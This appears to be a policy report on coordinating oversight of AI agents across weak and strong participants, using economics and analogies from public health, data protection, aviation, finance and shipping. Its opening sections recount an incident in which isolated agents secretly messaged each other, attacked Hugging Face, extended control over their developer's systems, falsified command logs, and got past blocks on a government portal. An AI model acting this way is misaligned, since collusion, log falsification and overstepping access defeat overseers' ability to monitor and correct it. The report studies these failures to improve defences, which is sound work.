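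OpenAI's next alert, on 19 July, concerned unusual account activity within its own research environment. Staff saw no connection with Hugging Face at first. They began stopping the active evaluations five and a half hours after the alert, and in the meantime the agents extended their control over OpenAI's infrastructure. The attack on Hugging Face had ended on 13 July without leading OpenAI to stop anything. If the agents had then left OpenAI's own systems alone, this alert would not have occurred.

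Making the connection required evidence from both companies, because neither company's own records were enough to identify the incident. This is the observability gap that Chocron and colleagues describe. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored with an outside service, and contacted Hugging Face again. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response, and its investigators had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside account.

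We can't be sure how much the public disclosure helped. OpenAI would probably have contacted Hugging Face on finding the credentials even without the 16 July disclosure. But the disclosure meant that Hugging Face had finished much of its analysis, and both companies knew there was an incident to compare with. They made the connection within four days of the disclosure.

Stopping the agents and confirming that they had stopped took longer. OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work with the relevant family of internal models by 23 July, but it then discovered another version still in use and shut that down on 29 July. This was ten days after the alert, even though the company controlled every computer involved.

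### What the independent investigators found

METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, sent three investigators to OpenAI for a total of six days. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), does not assess OpenAI's monitoring, because their agreement with the company excluded the effectiveness of its safeguards and of its own investigation. Nearly all their data dated from 7 July or later. The account of the signals in May and June, and of the decision not to stop, therefore comes from OpenAI alone. News reports such as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) repeat it without independently confirming it.

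They found that roughly 1,200 agents that were meant to be isolated sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Many stated their intentions openly in their reasoning text, so a monitor that read this text would have had plenty of evidence.

OpenAI claims that its current system for monitoring reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. The claim is plausible given what the investigators read, but they did not test it, and it is easier to build a monitor for a known incident than for an unknown one. Even an alert that early would not have prevented the breach if staff had responded as they did on 27 June.

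The agents' transcripts were less useful to the investigators as evidence. Most were missing a small amount of activity, often for technical reasons. In about 7% of them, the agents had deliberately misrepresented actions by making the record show one command while they ran another. All the examples found were small tests and easy to spot, but the investigators could not rule out subtler ones. In a passage about training, OpenAI reports that no such attempt it observed affected the logs its monitors use. The two statements may refer to different runs, and anyone who relies on such logs would need to know whether they do.

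Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long, which was far too much for three people to read. They used roughly $400,000 worth of OpenAI's computing services for the analysis and gave much of the work to AI agents, which made errors that the investigators sometimes took a while to catch. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. The investigators warned that it tended to adopt the perspective of the agents it was reviewing, and that they might not have noticed if it had lied. Shared blind spots can therefore affect a later investigation as well as a monitor. Few regulators could afford even this imperfect review without the developer's help.

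### Different strengths at different steps

A single rating of each organisation's capacity would be misleading in both cases. OpenAI began stopping its evaluations within hours on 19 July, but took weeks to discover that one of its agents had entered a government website. Services Australia missed the agent entirely, but confirmed the vulnerability within a working week of receiving the email. Hugging Face was good at detecting and removing the agents but had no power over their source. It is more useful to ask which participant can perform the next step, and whether the information it needs will arrive in time.

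The affected party may be the best detector, as Hugging Face was, but not always. Hugging Face had a security team with automated analysis, and the agents took thousands of actions in its systems. The Medicare portal was an old website that received one fairly brief visit. A better-equipped agency might have noticed the visit, or the visit might have been too inconspicuous for anyone to detect. The affected party detected the problem first in one of these two cases. Even if the two were a random sample, the share of all incidents that the affected party detects first could be anywhere from about 1% to 99%.

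These two incidents are not a random sample. Both became public, involved the same developer, and began in internal tests rather than in a product customers were using. We can learn little from them about how a retailer or a cloud company would handle a warning. Incidents in which somebody read an alert, stopped an agent and prevented any harm are also much less likely to produce a public report, so we can't estimate how often warnings fail from reported failures alone.

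It would help to know how common such behaviour is. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR called for independent investigators to have enough access to determine, for example, how often similar incidents occurred during training. Knowing how often staff had seen similar alerts, and how many were harmless, would also make it easier to judge the decision of 27 June. If 99 of the previous 100 alerts of that kind had been harmless, letting the run continue was an ordinary judgement that turned out badly, and a rule of always stopping would have meant 99 unnecessary interruptions. If staff had never seen an alert like it, their advice is much harder to defend.

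## Strengthening, replacing or excluding weak participants

A group can help a weak participant improve, give its work to somebody else or stop dealing with it. Governments have tried all three with weak national authorities in public health, data protection, aviation and banking. AI oversight is too new to have a similar record, so most of the evidence comes from these older fields by analogy.

### Why a strong participant might pay for a weak one

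Under the weakest-link rule, a strong participant gains nothing by spending more on its own monitoring. To get more protection, it has to raise the lowest contribution, which may mean paying for someone else's. Jayaraman and Kanbur (1999), in *International Public Goods and the Case for Foreign Aid*, asked when a purely self-interested rich country should pay for another country's contribution.

Whether a gift to another participant helps depends on the composition rule. Under summation, a gift changes nothing if both countries are equally efficient, because the donor cuts its own contribution by as much as the recipient adds. Under best-shot, a gift leaves the donor worse off, because the money comes out of the only contribution that counts. Under weakest-link, a gift increases protection for both, and the donor gains if the extra protection is worth more to it than the gift. A developer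 might therefore pay for a retailer's monitoring if misuse shifts to whichever deployer monitors least. But to find a flaw in a model that everyone uses, it should spend the money on its own researchers.

*Foreign aid and weakest-link international public goods* (Lei, Tucker and Vesely, 2007) derives how much poorer a weak participant must be before a strong one gains from giving it money. Suppose each would like to spend a fraction *a* of its resources on protection. The strong one gains from giving only if the weak one has less than *a* times its resources, and it should stop when the weak one reaches that level. If *a* is two thirds, the strong one gains from helping a partner with half its resources. If *a* is one tenth, it gains only from helping a partner with less than a tenth of its resources. Companies that give protection a low priority will therefore help only much poorer partners.

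The table shows two pairs of players with 10 units between them, using the payoffs from an experiment by Lei and colleagues in which *a* is two thirds. It assumes that each pair settles on the best outcome available.

| Resources of the richer and poorer player | Gift | Protection | Richer player's payoff | Poorer player's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.25 and 1.75 | None | 1 | 19 | 9 |
| 8.25 and 1.75 | 3 | 3 | 27 | 25 |
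| 6.25 and 3.75 | None | 2 | 25 | 19 |
| 6.25 and 3.75 | 1 | 3 | 27 | 25 |

In the more unequal pair, the richer player gives away over a third of its resources and its payoff rises by 42%, compared with 8% in the more equal pair.

Helping becomes much more expensive when there are many weak participants. A developer with 10,000 business customers would have to pay for every one that falls below the new minimum, and other companies would share the benefit. *On the voluntary provision of “weakest‐link” public goods* (Barbieri and Malueg, 2019) shows that everyone gains when even one participant's costs are likely to be lower. So although the weakest-link rule discourages participants from free-riding on each other's protection, free-riding can return when somebody has to pay for the weakest, because each potential donor has a reason to wait for another to pay.

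An agreement to share the cost might solve this. *Public Good Agreements under the Weakest-link Technology* (Caparrós and Finus, 2016) models countries that can each join an agreement or stay outside it. Countries that are alike don't need an agreement. Among unequal countries, cooperation fails without payments between them, but with the right payments even an agreement that includes every country can be stable. Each member receives what it would have had by leaving, plus a share of the gain from cooperating. To set such payments for AI companies, someone would need to know how much each would gain by leaving, which the companies have reasons to conceal.

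A strong participant may also be able to protect itself alone. Hirshleifer's original example of the weakest-link rule was an island where each landowner builds part of a sea wall, so the lowest part determines whether everyone is flooded. Brooks, in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*, objects that a landowner can build a wall around his own property. If two people each own half of a square island, each has a coast as long as two sides of the square. Enclosing one half completely takes a wall three sides long, 50% more than that owner needs for the coast alone. If the neighbour then walls the other coast, together they will have built five sides of wall when four would have protected both.

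The online shop that an agent is flooding can similarly block unknown agents from its website. The shop will help the retailer only if helping is cheaper than blocking. Participants cannot block some harms this way, such as the misuse of stolen model weights, and for those harms the case for helping the weakest participants remains strong.

### Money or help in kind

A developer that decides to help a retailer can give it money for monitoring or supply the monitoring directly. The retailer can use money to buy what it needs most, but it can also spend it on something else. Vicary and Sandler analysed this choice theoretically in *Weakest-link public goods* (2002). According to Lei and colleagues, their analysis showed that money can be better for both donor and recipient when the two are equally efficient at producing protection. Caparrós and Finus add that the case for money is stronger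 if the recipient can produce protection more cheaply than the donor.

Help in kind should therefore work better when the donor is the more efficient producer. This is probably common in AI monitoring, because a developer that already has a good monitor can run it on another customer's traffic at little extra cost, while a small retailer would have to start from scratch.

Lei and colleagues tested the choice with 140 students in New Zealand. Each student played 30 rounds with the same partner. In every round, the partners could first make a gift and then chose how much to contribute, and the lower of their two totals set the protection level for both. Some pairs could give only money, some could give only direct contributions to the partner's side, and some could give either. In theory, all of these pairs should have reached a protection level of 3. The table gives the averages for the last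 20 rounds.

| Resources of the two partners | Money only | In kind only | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.25 and 3.75 | 2.42 | 2.20 | 2.36 |
| 8.25 and 1.75 | 2.46 | 2.77 | 2.89 |

Money worked better in the more equal pairs, mainly because the partners wasted less through mismatched contributions. Help in kind worked better in the very unequal pairs, where poorer partners who received money kept too much of it. When richer partners could choose, they preferred to give in kind in both types of pair, even though this was not always best for them.

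In the very unequal pairs, the best plan with help in kind was for the richer partner to make both contributions while the poorer partner kept all of its 1.75 units. Under this plan, the richer partner in effect replaces the poorer one, which will be no more capable than before if the help stops.

The students could not attach conditions to their gifts, which made money riskier than it needs to be. A developer could, for example, pay a retailer according to how many planted problems it detects. The experiment also left out a disadvantage of help in kind. A retailer that replaces its own monitor with the developer's will miss the problems that the developer's monitor misses.

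### What public health has learned from strengthening weak states

The International Health Regulations, a binding agreement among 196 states, are one of the largest attempts to strengthen weak overseers. Each state must build the capacity to detect, report and respond to outbreaks that could cross borders, and must rate its own progress every year. In 2016, after the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, the World Health Organization (WHO) added voluntary evaluations in which outside experts also rate a state's progress.

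Bishowkarma, Bell and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating global public health security preparedness capacity*, compared 108 cases in which a state rated its own capacity and outside experts rated it in the same year. On a 100-point scale, the 93 states rated themselves 13 points higher on average than the experts did. The gap was over 20 points for early warning and for emergency response, so self-ratings were especially unreliable for detecting problems and acting on them. States with middling scores disagreed with the experts most, perhaps partly because states near the top of the scale have little room to overrate themselves.

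The average gap fell from 20 points in 2016–2017 to 6 in 2022–2023. By then, only three of 28 measures still differed significantly, including one on the national office that exchanges warnings with the WHO. States may have become more candid, but the WHO had also rewritten both questionnaires to make them more alike, and different states took part in each period. The researchers work for the WHO, which designed both questionnaires.

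The gap makes it hard to judge whether a state has improved. Uganda's score rose from 50% in 2017 to 60% in 2021, according to *Building National Health Security Through a Rapid Self-Assessment and Annual Operational Plan*. Outside experts took part in the first assessment, but the second was a self-assessment. The 10-point rise is smaller than the average difference between the two methods, so Uganda might have scored higher without becoming better prepared.

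The COVID-19 pandemic tested whether even the outside experts' scores predicted how well countries would detect and respond to an outbreak. Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues (2020), in *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score for health*, studied how quickly countries detected their first case. Among the 26 that had done so by 20 February 2020, the risk of importing the virus by air from China explained about a third of the variation in detection time, or nearly two thirds without Nepal, an outlier. Preparedness scores explained very little more in either case. The scores didn't predict deaths by July 2020 either. If anything, countries with higher scores reported more deaths per million.

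Some of this was due to better detection. A country that tests widely records more of its COVID-19 deaths, just as a firm with good monitoring reports more of its incidents. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* corrects for under-reporting and for the age of each population, and allows for differences in income. Before the corrections, a 10% higher score on a widely used preparedness index was associated with about 3% more deaths after 300 days, though chance could explain the difference. After them, it was associated with about 10% fewer, though the margin of error includes no difference. The association was strongest for the outside experts' detection scores.

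The date of the comparison matters too. Goldschmidt (2022) found in *The Global Health Security Index* that, among the larger EU countries and the UK, better-prepared countries had higher death rates early in the pandemic. The relationship had disappeared by the end of 2020, and by July 2021 the better-prepared countries had lower death rates. An evaluation of AI overseers in the first weeks after an incident could be just as misleading.

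Results for self-ratings are also mixed. Santalucia, Sorrentino and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from COVID-19*, reviewed nine studies and found that countries with higher self-ratings generally had fewer cases and deaths. The benefit faded as the pandemic went on, and some highly rated countries suffered badly.

The scores seem to be more useful for familiar diseases. *Evaluation of joint external evaluation to COVID-19 and other infectious diseases mortality* reports that, across 96 countries, those with higher scores had fewer deaths from other infections, but the scores predicted COVID-19 outcomes poorly. *Analyzing self-evaluation capacity scores related to infectious disease control in International Health* cites a study of 2010–2016 in which a 10% higher capacity score was associated with 14–20% fewer cross-border disease incidents. But richer countries tend to have both better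 scores and healthier populations, and none of these studies compares countries that received foreign aid with similar ones that did not. The studies suggest that capacity helps, at least against known threats, but they don't show that foreign aid increases it.

*Joint External Evaluation scores and communicable disease deaths* reports that a WHO review committee concluded the regulations were largely sound but states had not implemented them sufficiently. If that is right, getting states to follow the existing rules would have helped more than improving the rules.

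### Giving the task to a central body

Teaching 27 national authorities to test frontier AI models would take years, and they would compete for the same few specialists. A central body can hire one strong team, negotiate access to a model once and share its findings with everyone. When the task is to find a flaw in a widely used model, 26 more teams would mostly repeat the first team's work.

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, shows how much depends on which participant takes over from the others. Since May 2018, a company active in several member states has dealt mainly with the authority where it has its main EU establishment. That authority leads investigations on behalf of the others. Many large technology companies, including Meta, Google and TikTok, have their European headquarters in Ireland, so the Irish Data Protection Commission leads investigations into them. The law thus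 replaced many regulators with one, selected by the company's location regardless of whether it was the best equipped.

Some major cases have been slow. The campaign group noyb complained about Facebook and Instagram on 25 May 2018, the day the law took effect, and the Irish commission did not issue its decisions until 31 December 2022. Other authorities have also found the commission too lenient. When it proposed fining WhatsApp €30–50 million, other authorities objected, and the board on which they all sit required a higher amount. The final fine, in 2021, was €225 million.

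These prominent cases may not be typical. The delays don't prove that the Irish commission lacked capacity, because the law was new, the companies contested it and consulting the other authorities takes time. The commission also fined Meta a record €1.2 billion in 2023, but only after the board insisted on a fine. Whatever caused the delays, a stronger authority elsewhere could object to a draft decision but could not take over a slow investigation.

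The GDPR provides a partial backup. In urgent cases, another authority can act within its own territory for up to three months. Norway used this power against Meta's behavioural advertising in July 2023, and in October the European Data Protection Board decided to extend the ban across the European Economic Area.

A procedural reform that the EU adopted in late 2025 gives the lead authority 15 months to produce a draft decision in an ordinary cross-border case, with up to 12 more for a complex one. A simpler procedure has a 12-month limit. The new rules apply from April 2027, so it is too early to measure their effect. They should make slow authorities easier to identify, but a deadline does not provide more staff, and an overloaded authority could meet it by investigating less thoroughly.

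The AI Act goes further by giving some of the hardest technical work to the Commission's AI Office. The office can supervise general-purpose models, and it can also directly supervise an AI system if the same company made both the system and its underlying model. In its 2025 Digital Omnibus proposal, the Commission sought to make this power exclusive and extend it to AI built into very large online platforms and search engines. The EU has since adopted the Omnibus with amendments. The office can supervise the price agent because one developer made both the agent and its model, although few of the Act's duties apply to such an agent.

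National authorities remain responsible for most other systems, but the Act gives them access to outside help. An authority that can't complete an investigation because it lacks information about the underlying model can ask the AI Office to obtain it. It can also call on a scientific panel of independent experts and on EU testing facilities that provide technical advice. The panel can alert the AI Office to a possible systemic risk, so the office doesn't have to rely only on developers for warnings. When an agent is causing harm, the value of this help to an authority will depend on how quickly it arrives.

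The main objection to a central body is that its failures can affect every country at once. When the AI Office had to wait months to test Mythos, all 27 countries were without its assessment. If its tests can't detect some kind of problem, national authorities that rely on them will miss it too. A central body is also further from where the damage occurs. A national medicines regulator already knows which hospitals use a system and whom to call at night, but a central office would have to find out.

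Testing may be easier to centralise than enforcement. *Transnational public goods* (Arce and Sandler, 2001) classifies treaty verification as a better-shot task, in which the largest effort matters most, and treaty enforcement as a weaker-link task, in which the smallest effort matters most. Similarly, one competent laboratory can show that an AI system is dangerous and tell everyone, but the system remains in use wherever the local authority fails to act. It would be sensible for a central body to do most of the testing and for local authorities to enforce the results, with someone else able to step in, as Norway did, when the responsible authority is too slow.

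### Excluding weak participants

Exclusion can work immediately and doesn't need the weak participant's cooperation. In the chain of escalation through participants A to E, removing E raises the probability that a warning gets through from 1.3% to 13%. The threat of exclusion also gives other weak participants a reason to improve.

The US Federal Aviation Administration uses a limited form of exclusion. It rates whether other countries' aviation authorities meet international safety standards. If an authority fails, airlines from that country can continue their existing flights to the United States under closer inspection, but cannot add new ones. India regained its top rating in April 2015 after 14 months, Mexico in September 2023 after almost 28 months and Thailand in April 2025 after more than nine years.

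All three authorities eventually met the standards, but they might have improved without the downgrade. Mexico also received technical help from the United States, so its recovery doesn't show what the downgrade could have achieved alone. Downgrades also penalised careful airlines, which could not expand if their national authority was weak. Mexican airlines could not add US routes during the downgrade, while their American competitors could still add flights to Mexico.

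The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body, keeps a "grey list" of countries with weak controls on illicit money, and being listed can harm a country's wider economy. Banks are not required to stop dealing with listed countries, but banks and investors often become more cautious. *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021), an International Monetary Fund study, estimates that listing reduces capital inflows by 7.6% of GDP on average. A poor state could lose money that it needs to build better controls.

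The pressure seems to change laws. In *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019), Morse finds that listed countries made terrorist financing a crime sooner than others. A new law is easy for outsiders to check, but it doesn't show that banks or police detect more of the crime. In 2024, the task force changed its criteria to focus on countries with larger financial sectors and give the least developed countries more time.

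Exclusion can also make activity harder to monitor. People who lose their bank accounts may use cash, and a retailer that loses access to a hosted AI model can download one and run it without the developer's monitoring. If participants A to E each watch a fifth of the activity, and the group excludes E but the activity E watched continues unmonitored, the share of problems detected falls from 54% to 52%. But the average detection rate among the remaining four rises to 65%, so the group's own statistics would show an improvement.

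Whether exclusion helps depends on where the excluded participant's activity goes. If just over 15% of E's activity moves to the other four, and the rest continues unwatched, the group detects slightly more than before. If the group excludes D instead, half of D's activity has to move for the group to break even, because D was detecting three times as much as E. These figures assume that problems are spread randomly across the activity. If people who want to cause harm seek out the least monitored place, they will prefer any unwatched activity to E.

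Some participants can't or shouldn't be excluded. A group of companies can't remove a country's regulator or the shop that their agent is flooding, and it would be reckless to exclude the only participant that can switch the agent off. A developer can exclude its customers, but the aviation example suggests a more moderate approach. If a retailer monitors its agents poorly, the developer could let the existing ones continue under closer supervision and refuse to approve new ones until the retailer passes a test.

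### Incapacity or unwillingness

The best policy depends partly on why participants fail. In *On Compliance* (1993), Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argue that states generally intend to keep their treaties, and that they usually fall short because the text is ambiguous, they lack the capacity, or the necessary changes take time. Punishment does little to fix these problems, so Chayes and Chayes favour clarifying the rules, helping states comply and discussing failures openly.

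Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996), reply that compliance is often high because treaties require little that states would not have done anyway. They call an agreement deep if it requires states to act very differently from how they would have acted without it. States have more to gain by cheating on deep agreements, so these agreements need stronger enforcement.

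The Helsinki Protocol of 1985 illustrates their point. It required European countries to cut sulphur emissions by 30% from their 1980 level. Arce and Sandler report that most signatories had met this target or were well on the way by the time they adopted the treaty, and that on average they had made two thirds of the cut before drafting began. The United Kingdom, whose situation was very different, did not sign. High compliance among the signatories was therefore weak evidence that the treaty had changed much.

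AI rules can have the same flaw. If a law requires developers to keep logs that they already keep, every developer will comply, but nobody will detect more problems than before. Chayes and Chayes could still be right about a small retailer that wants to monitor its agents but doesn't know how, while Downs and colleagues are right about a large developer that would have to delay a profitable product.

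Mengesha combines the two views by proposing a public registry of response plans, in which companies and public bodies would state in advance what would make them act and what they would then do. Mengesha suggests that transparency may improve coordination substantially even without legal commitments, but also proposes bonds that participants would forfeit if they failed to act when their own trigger occurred. A bond could deter a company from ignoring a warning, but it would also punish a company that never noticed the trigger, unless drills had first shown that the company could detect it.

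A trial could help distinguish incapacity from unwillingness. A regulator or marketplace could randomly assign similar deployers to four groups. It could offer the first group free monitoring and trained staff, impose larger penalties on the second, do both for the third and change nothing for the fourth. It could then plant problems that staff can't distinguish from real ones and measure how each group responds.

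| What the testers observe | If deployers are unable | If deployers are unwilling |
|---|---|---|
| Free monitoring and staff, same penalties | They detect and report many more problems | They leave the tools unused, or detect more but report few |
| Larger penalties, no help | Reports hardly change at first | Reports rise within days |
| Equally difficult problems, some of them costly to admit | They miss both kinds about equally often | They mostly fail to report the costly ones |
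| Internal records of problems they did not report | No alert, or an alert that nobody understood | Staff understood the problem and held it back |

Penalties can eventually increase capacity as well, so the trial should record results early and often. A deployer that reports more problems the week after a penalty rises was probably already noticing them. If reports rise a year later, it may have used the time to hire staff and buy a monitor.

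Internal records can also show why a participant responded slowly in a particular case. OpenAI, for example, said it was late to tell Services Australia about the Medicare incident because it was establishing the facts. If its records show that staff were still resolving important doubts in September, better tools might have shortened the delay. If staff had finished weeks earlier and were waiting for approval, a legal deadline would probably have shortened it more.

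A regulator that can't run a trial can offer help before it imposes penalties, which helps tell whether a deployer is unable or unwilling to improve. A deployer that accepts a free monitor and improves didn't need to be punished. One that refuses may have a good reason, such as a duty to protect its customers' data, so the regulator should ask for the reason and offer a version that addresses it. If the deployer refuses that too, incapacity is a much less likely explanation for its weak oversight.

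## Limiting how far one participant's failure can spread

A retailer that monitors its pricing agent badly may turn down help, have nobody to take over the task and be too useful to exclude. The other participants can still arrange their work so that the retailer's failures do less damage. The case for the seven designs below rests mostly on calculations and analogies with other fields.

### A second watcher

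Suppose participant E detects 10% of problems in its part of the activity, and participant C, which detects 60%, also watches that part. If they err independently, C catches 60% of the problems that E misses, so together they detect 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 64%.

Shared blind spots matter little in this case. If C detects everything that E detects, the total is 60%, and if they never detect the same problem, it is 70%. Overlap matters much more when both participants are good at detecting problems. Two participants that each detect 80% of problems could together miss between 0% and 20%.

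C needs access to E's logs and enough staff to check them. If C can check only a quarter of E's sessions, chosen at random, the detection rate falls from 64% to about 24%. C would do better to check the sessions in which an agent could do the most damage. These checks don't help if only E can stop the agent and E doesn't respond.

### Fewer powers for poorly monitored agents

A developer or marketplace can also limit what an agent may do according to how well its deployer can monitor it. The expected damage from undetected problems is

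number of problems × share missed × damage from each missed problem

A deployer that detects 10% of problems misses nine times as many as one that detects 90%. For the two to cause the same expected damage, the weaker deployer's agent would have to be limited to a ninth as much harm per missed problem.

For example, the developer could limit the price agent to ten requests a minute on any one website. The faulty stopping condition would still make it request the same pages all night, but the shop's website could handle the load, even if nobody noticed the fault. The developer could also cap an agent's spending, stop it from changing files or let it run only when the retailer has someone on duty.

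The software around the agent has to enforce these limits, because an agent may find a way past a restriction. The agent that entered the Medicare portal repeatedly ran into blocks and got around them, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. Limits on single agents also don't cap the total number of requests from many agents. If 1,000 retailers each send an agent that makes ten requests a minute, the shop still receives 10,000 requests a minute.

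Weaker deployers get a less useful product under this design, and some may switch to a downloaded model with no limits. The developer can make this less likely by granting more powers to any deployer that detects enough planted problems.

### Stopping when nobody answers

A *safe default* determines what happens when a participant doesn't respond. Reid and colleagues illustrate the idea with a chatbot that asks a booking agent to arrange an employee's trip to Sydney. If the chatbot sends an ordinary sentence, the booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive leaving from head office and books a business-class flight from the wrong airport. When the chatbot has to fill in a form instead, the booking agent finds the departure airport missing and asks for it.

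The same approach works for missing approvals. An *approval rule* blocks a risky action until somebody confirms it. A *clearance period* lets the action go ahead after a fixed time unless somebody objects. If the clearance period is 24 hours and objections go unread for 48, the action will go ahead before anyone reads them.

Suppose a reviewer answers 70% of requests in time and recognises 10% of the harmful actions among them. With a clearance period, the reviewer stops 7% of harmful actions. Under an approval rule, the 30% that get no answer also stay on hold, which raises the total to 37%. If the reviewer recognises 90% instead, the figures are 63% and 93%. The approval rule adds 30 percentage points in both cases because it blocks actions the reviewer doesn't answer. It doesn't stop harmful actions the reviewer approves, and it also holds up 30% of harmless ones.

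Both rules work only if waiting is safe. A price agent can wait until morning, but an agent that orders medicines for a hospital might do more harm by stopping than by making a mistake. Its safe default might be to repeat the last approved order. For actions that can be undone, Reid and colleagues suggest saving the agents' state at intervals so that staff can restore the last good state.

Approvals also take time. If an agent takes 1,000 actions a day and each review takes two minutes, the reviews take 33 hours a day. Limiting approval to the riskiest 3% of actions cuts that to one hour. Reid and colleagues call the wider problem oversight saturation, in which agents act faster than people can meaningfully check their actions.

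### Getting a warning past a silent participant

Under *timed escalation*, a warning that gets no answer within a set time goes to a named backup. This can make later participants backups for earlier ones. When a warning had to pass through all five participants, A to E, it got through 1.3% of the time. Suppose instead that any of the five can act on the warning, that their detection rates are also their chances of responding, and that the warning moves to the next participant after four hours without an answer. It then fails only if all five fail to respond, which happens 0.5% of the time. If the first four don't respond, the warning reaches the fifth after 16 hours.

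Passing unanswered warnings to backups helps only if the backups have the power to act. The response timer should run until somebody records a decision, because a warning may go no further if an automatic reply counts as an answer.

*Direct reporting* bypasses the weak participant. The shop could report the flood to the developer instead of to the retailer's customer service. But the shop has to know which developer to contact, and the developer has to sort through messages that the retailer might have filtered out. Tom's Hardware reports that Katy Gallagher, the Australian minister responsible for the public service, described the mailbox that received OpenAI's warning as prone to hoaxes. A separate channel for developers whose identity the agency has already checked would reduce that problem.

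According to HeadTopics, Australian national standards due by the end of 2026 would require a proper method for sending such warnings, and companies that report promptly are expected to receive some protection from penalties. That protection could encourage a company to report before it has established all the facts.

### Response plans agreed in advance

Timed escalation and direct reporting work better if participants have already agreed who will do what. Mengesha proposes a registry of such plans, the Scenario Response Registry, which a public authority would run for developers, cloud companies, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies.

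The registry would work in four steps.

1. An independent panel with rotating members writes a set of scenarios, such as a model that copies itself outside its developer's control.
2. Each organisation files its "if-then" plan, including the resources it has set aside.
3. The authority compares the plans, looks for gaps and overlaps, and suggests changes.
4. Drills and real incidents show which scenarios and plans need revision.

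The comparison in the third step could reveal problems that no organisation can find by reading only its own plan. A developer might plan to ask the cloud company to disconnect a runaway agent, while the cloud company plans to wait for a court order, so the agent would keep running. Ten retailers might also name the same developer as their backup without asking whether it could help all ten at once.

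Organisations that file good plans could get easier access to public contracts or computing resources, and those with poor plans could face more audits. Mengesha would start with a few willing organisations in one country or sector, since global agreement is unlikely for now. The scheme would need at least a set of scenarios, some organisations willing to file plans, a body to review the plans and regular exercises.

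Mengesha acknowledges that organisations may file detailed plans that they can't or won't carry out, and that having a plan may make them overconfident. The first danger is greatest for weak participants. For example, a small retailer could copy a bank's plan without having the bank's night staff. A safer plan would be one the retailer can follow, such as switching the agent off if it can't judge a warning within an hour. The authority could then test this with an unannounced drill.

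### Inspecting whatever arrives

The receiving participant can also make its own checks. In shipping, the country where a ship is registered, known as its flag state, is responsible for the ship's safety, but owners can choose a flag state with lax supervision. Ports have therefore inspected foreign ships for decades, and they detain dangerous ones until the owner fixes the problems.

Paris MoU's *Port State Control* (2026) reports the results of an inspection agreement between Canada and most of Europe's coastal states. In 2025, inspectors carried out 16,474 inspections, found deficiencies in 60% of them and detained the ship in 688 (4.2%). They also banned 19 ships from the region's ports. The agreement rates each flag with at least 30 inspections over three years as white, grey or black, and Hansa's *Paris MoU sees an increase in the number of ships detained* explains that this rating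 counts toward each ship's risk profile. Ships from a poorly rated flag state therefore receive more attention.

| Flag | List | Inspections, 2023–2025 | Detentions | Detention rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | White | 1,163 | 15 | 1.3% |
| Panama | White | 5,731 | 338 | 5.9% |
| India | Grey | 45 | 1 | 2.2% |
| Comoros | Black | 254 | 59 | 23% |
| Cameroon | Black | 138 | 44 | 32% |

The ten flags on the black list accounted for about 5% of inspections and 20% of detentions. India's flag ranks below Panama's despite a lower detention rate, because 45 inspections are too few to show that its ships are reliably safe. A marketplace that rated small deployers would also have too little data to show that they are reliably safe.

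Inspections find unsafe ships, but their effect on accidents is harder to establish. The Tokyo MoU, the equivalent agreement in the Asia-Pacific region, claims that a falling casualty rate and its strong correlation with the detention rate prove that inspections work (*Tokyo MoU releases their PSC Annual Report for 2025*). Newer ships and better navigation could also have reduced accidents. Inspections also miss some dangerous ships. The Paris MoU warns that substandard ships may pass through its members' waters without calling at a port.

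An online shop could similarly require visiting agents to identify their operator, limit how fast they request pages and refuse those that don't comply. This protects the shop even if the retailer and the developer do nothing. But a shop that blocks an agent usually can't identify it well enough to warn other shops, whereas European ports record their findings in a shared database, so inspectors at the next port can see that a ship was detained. The receiving side may also be weak, as the Medicare portal was, and small shops would probably need their hosting company to make the checks.

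### How many parties could have prevented the harm

Several of these designs give more than one participant a chance to prevent harm. Mohsen and Naumov (2026) formalize this idea in *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making*. They call a party responsible for a harmful outcome if, at some point on the way to it, that party had a strategy that would have prevented the harm whatever the others did. An arrangement has *peer k-oversight* if every harmful outcome has at least k responsible parties.

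In their first example, three factories stand among three lakes, A, B and C. Each factory has to dump one load of waste into one of two lakes, and two loads in the same lake kill its fish. The first factory chooses between A and B, then the second between B and C, then the third between A and C. If the first uses A and the second uses C, the third kills fish whichever lake it chooses. The first two could not have guaranteed safety either, because the outcome depended on later choices, so none of the factories is responsible for the dead fish. If one company controls the second and third factories, it can always keep the three loads apart, so the arrangement has 1-oversight.

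The second example has six factories, two for each pair of lakes, and fish die only if all four factories beside a lake put their loads in it. One party controls the first three factories, one for each pair of lakes, and another controls the last three. The first party can put one load in each lake. The other three factories can then add at most two loads to any lake, for a total of three, so the fish survive. The second party can protect the fish in the same way. This is 2-oversight because fish die only if both parties fail to use a strategy that would have saved them.

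Mohsen and Naumov prove that whenever k-oversight is possible, it can be achieved with just k parties by reassigning who makes each decision. The proof numbers each stage of the process by roughly how many separate mistakes lie between that stage and unavoidable harm. No single decision lowers the number by more than one, and there is always an option that doesn't lower it. One party makes all the decisions at number k, another makes those at k − 1, and so on down to 1. The process has to pass through every number to reach harm, so each of the k parties must have made an avoidable mistake. Mohsen and Naumov also give an efficient method for finding such an arrangement or showing that none exists.

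The theorem guarantees that each party has a preventive strategy, but a weak party may not be able to find or use it. In the model, every party knows what has happened so far when it decides, but a retailer may have a switch to turn off the price agent and no way of knowing that the agent is flooding a shop.

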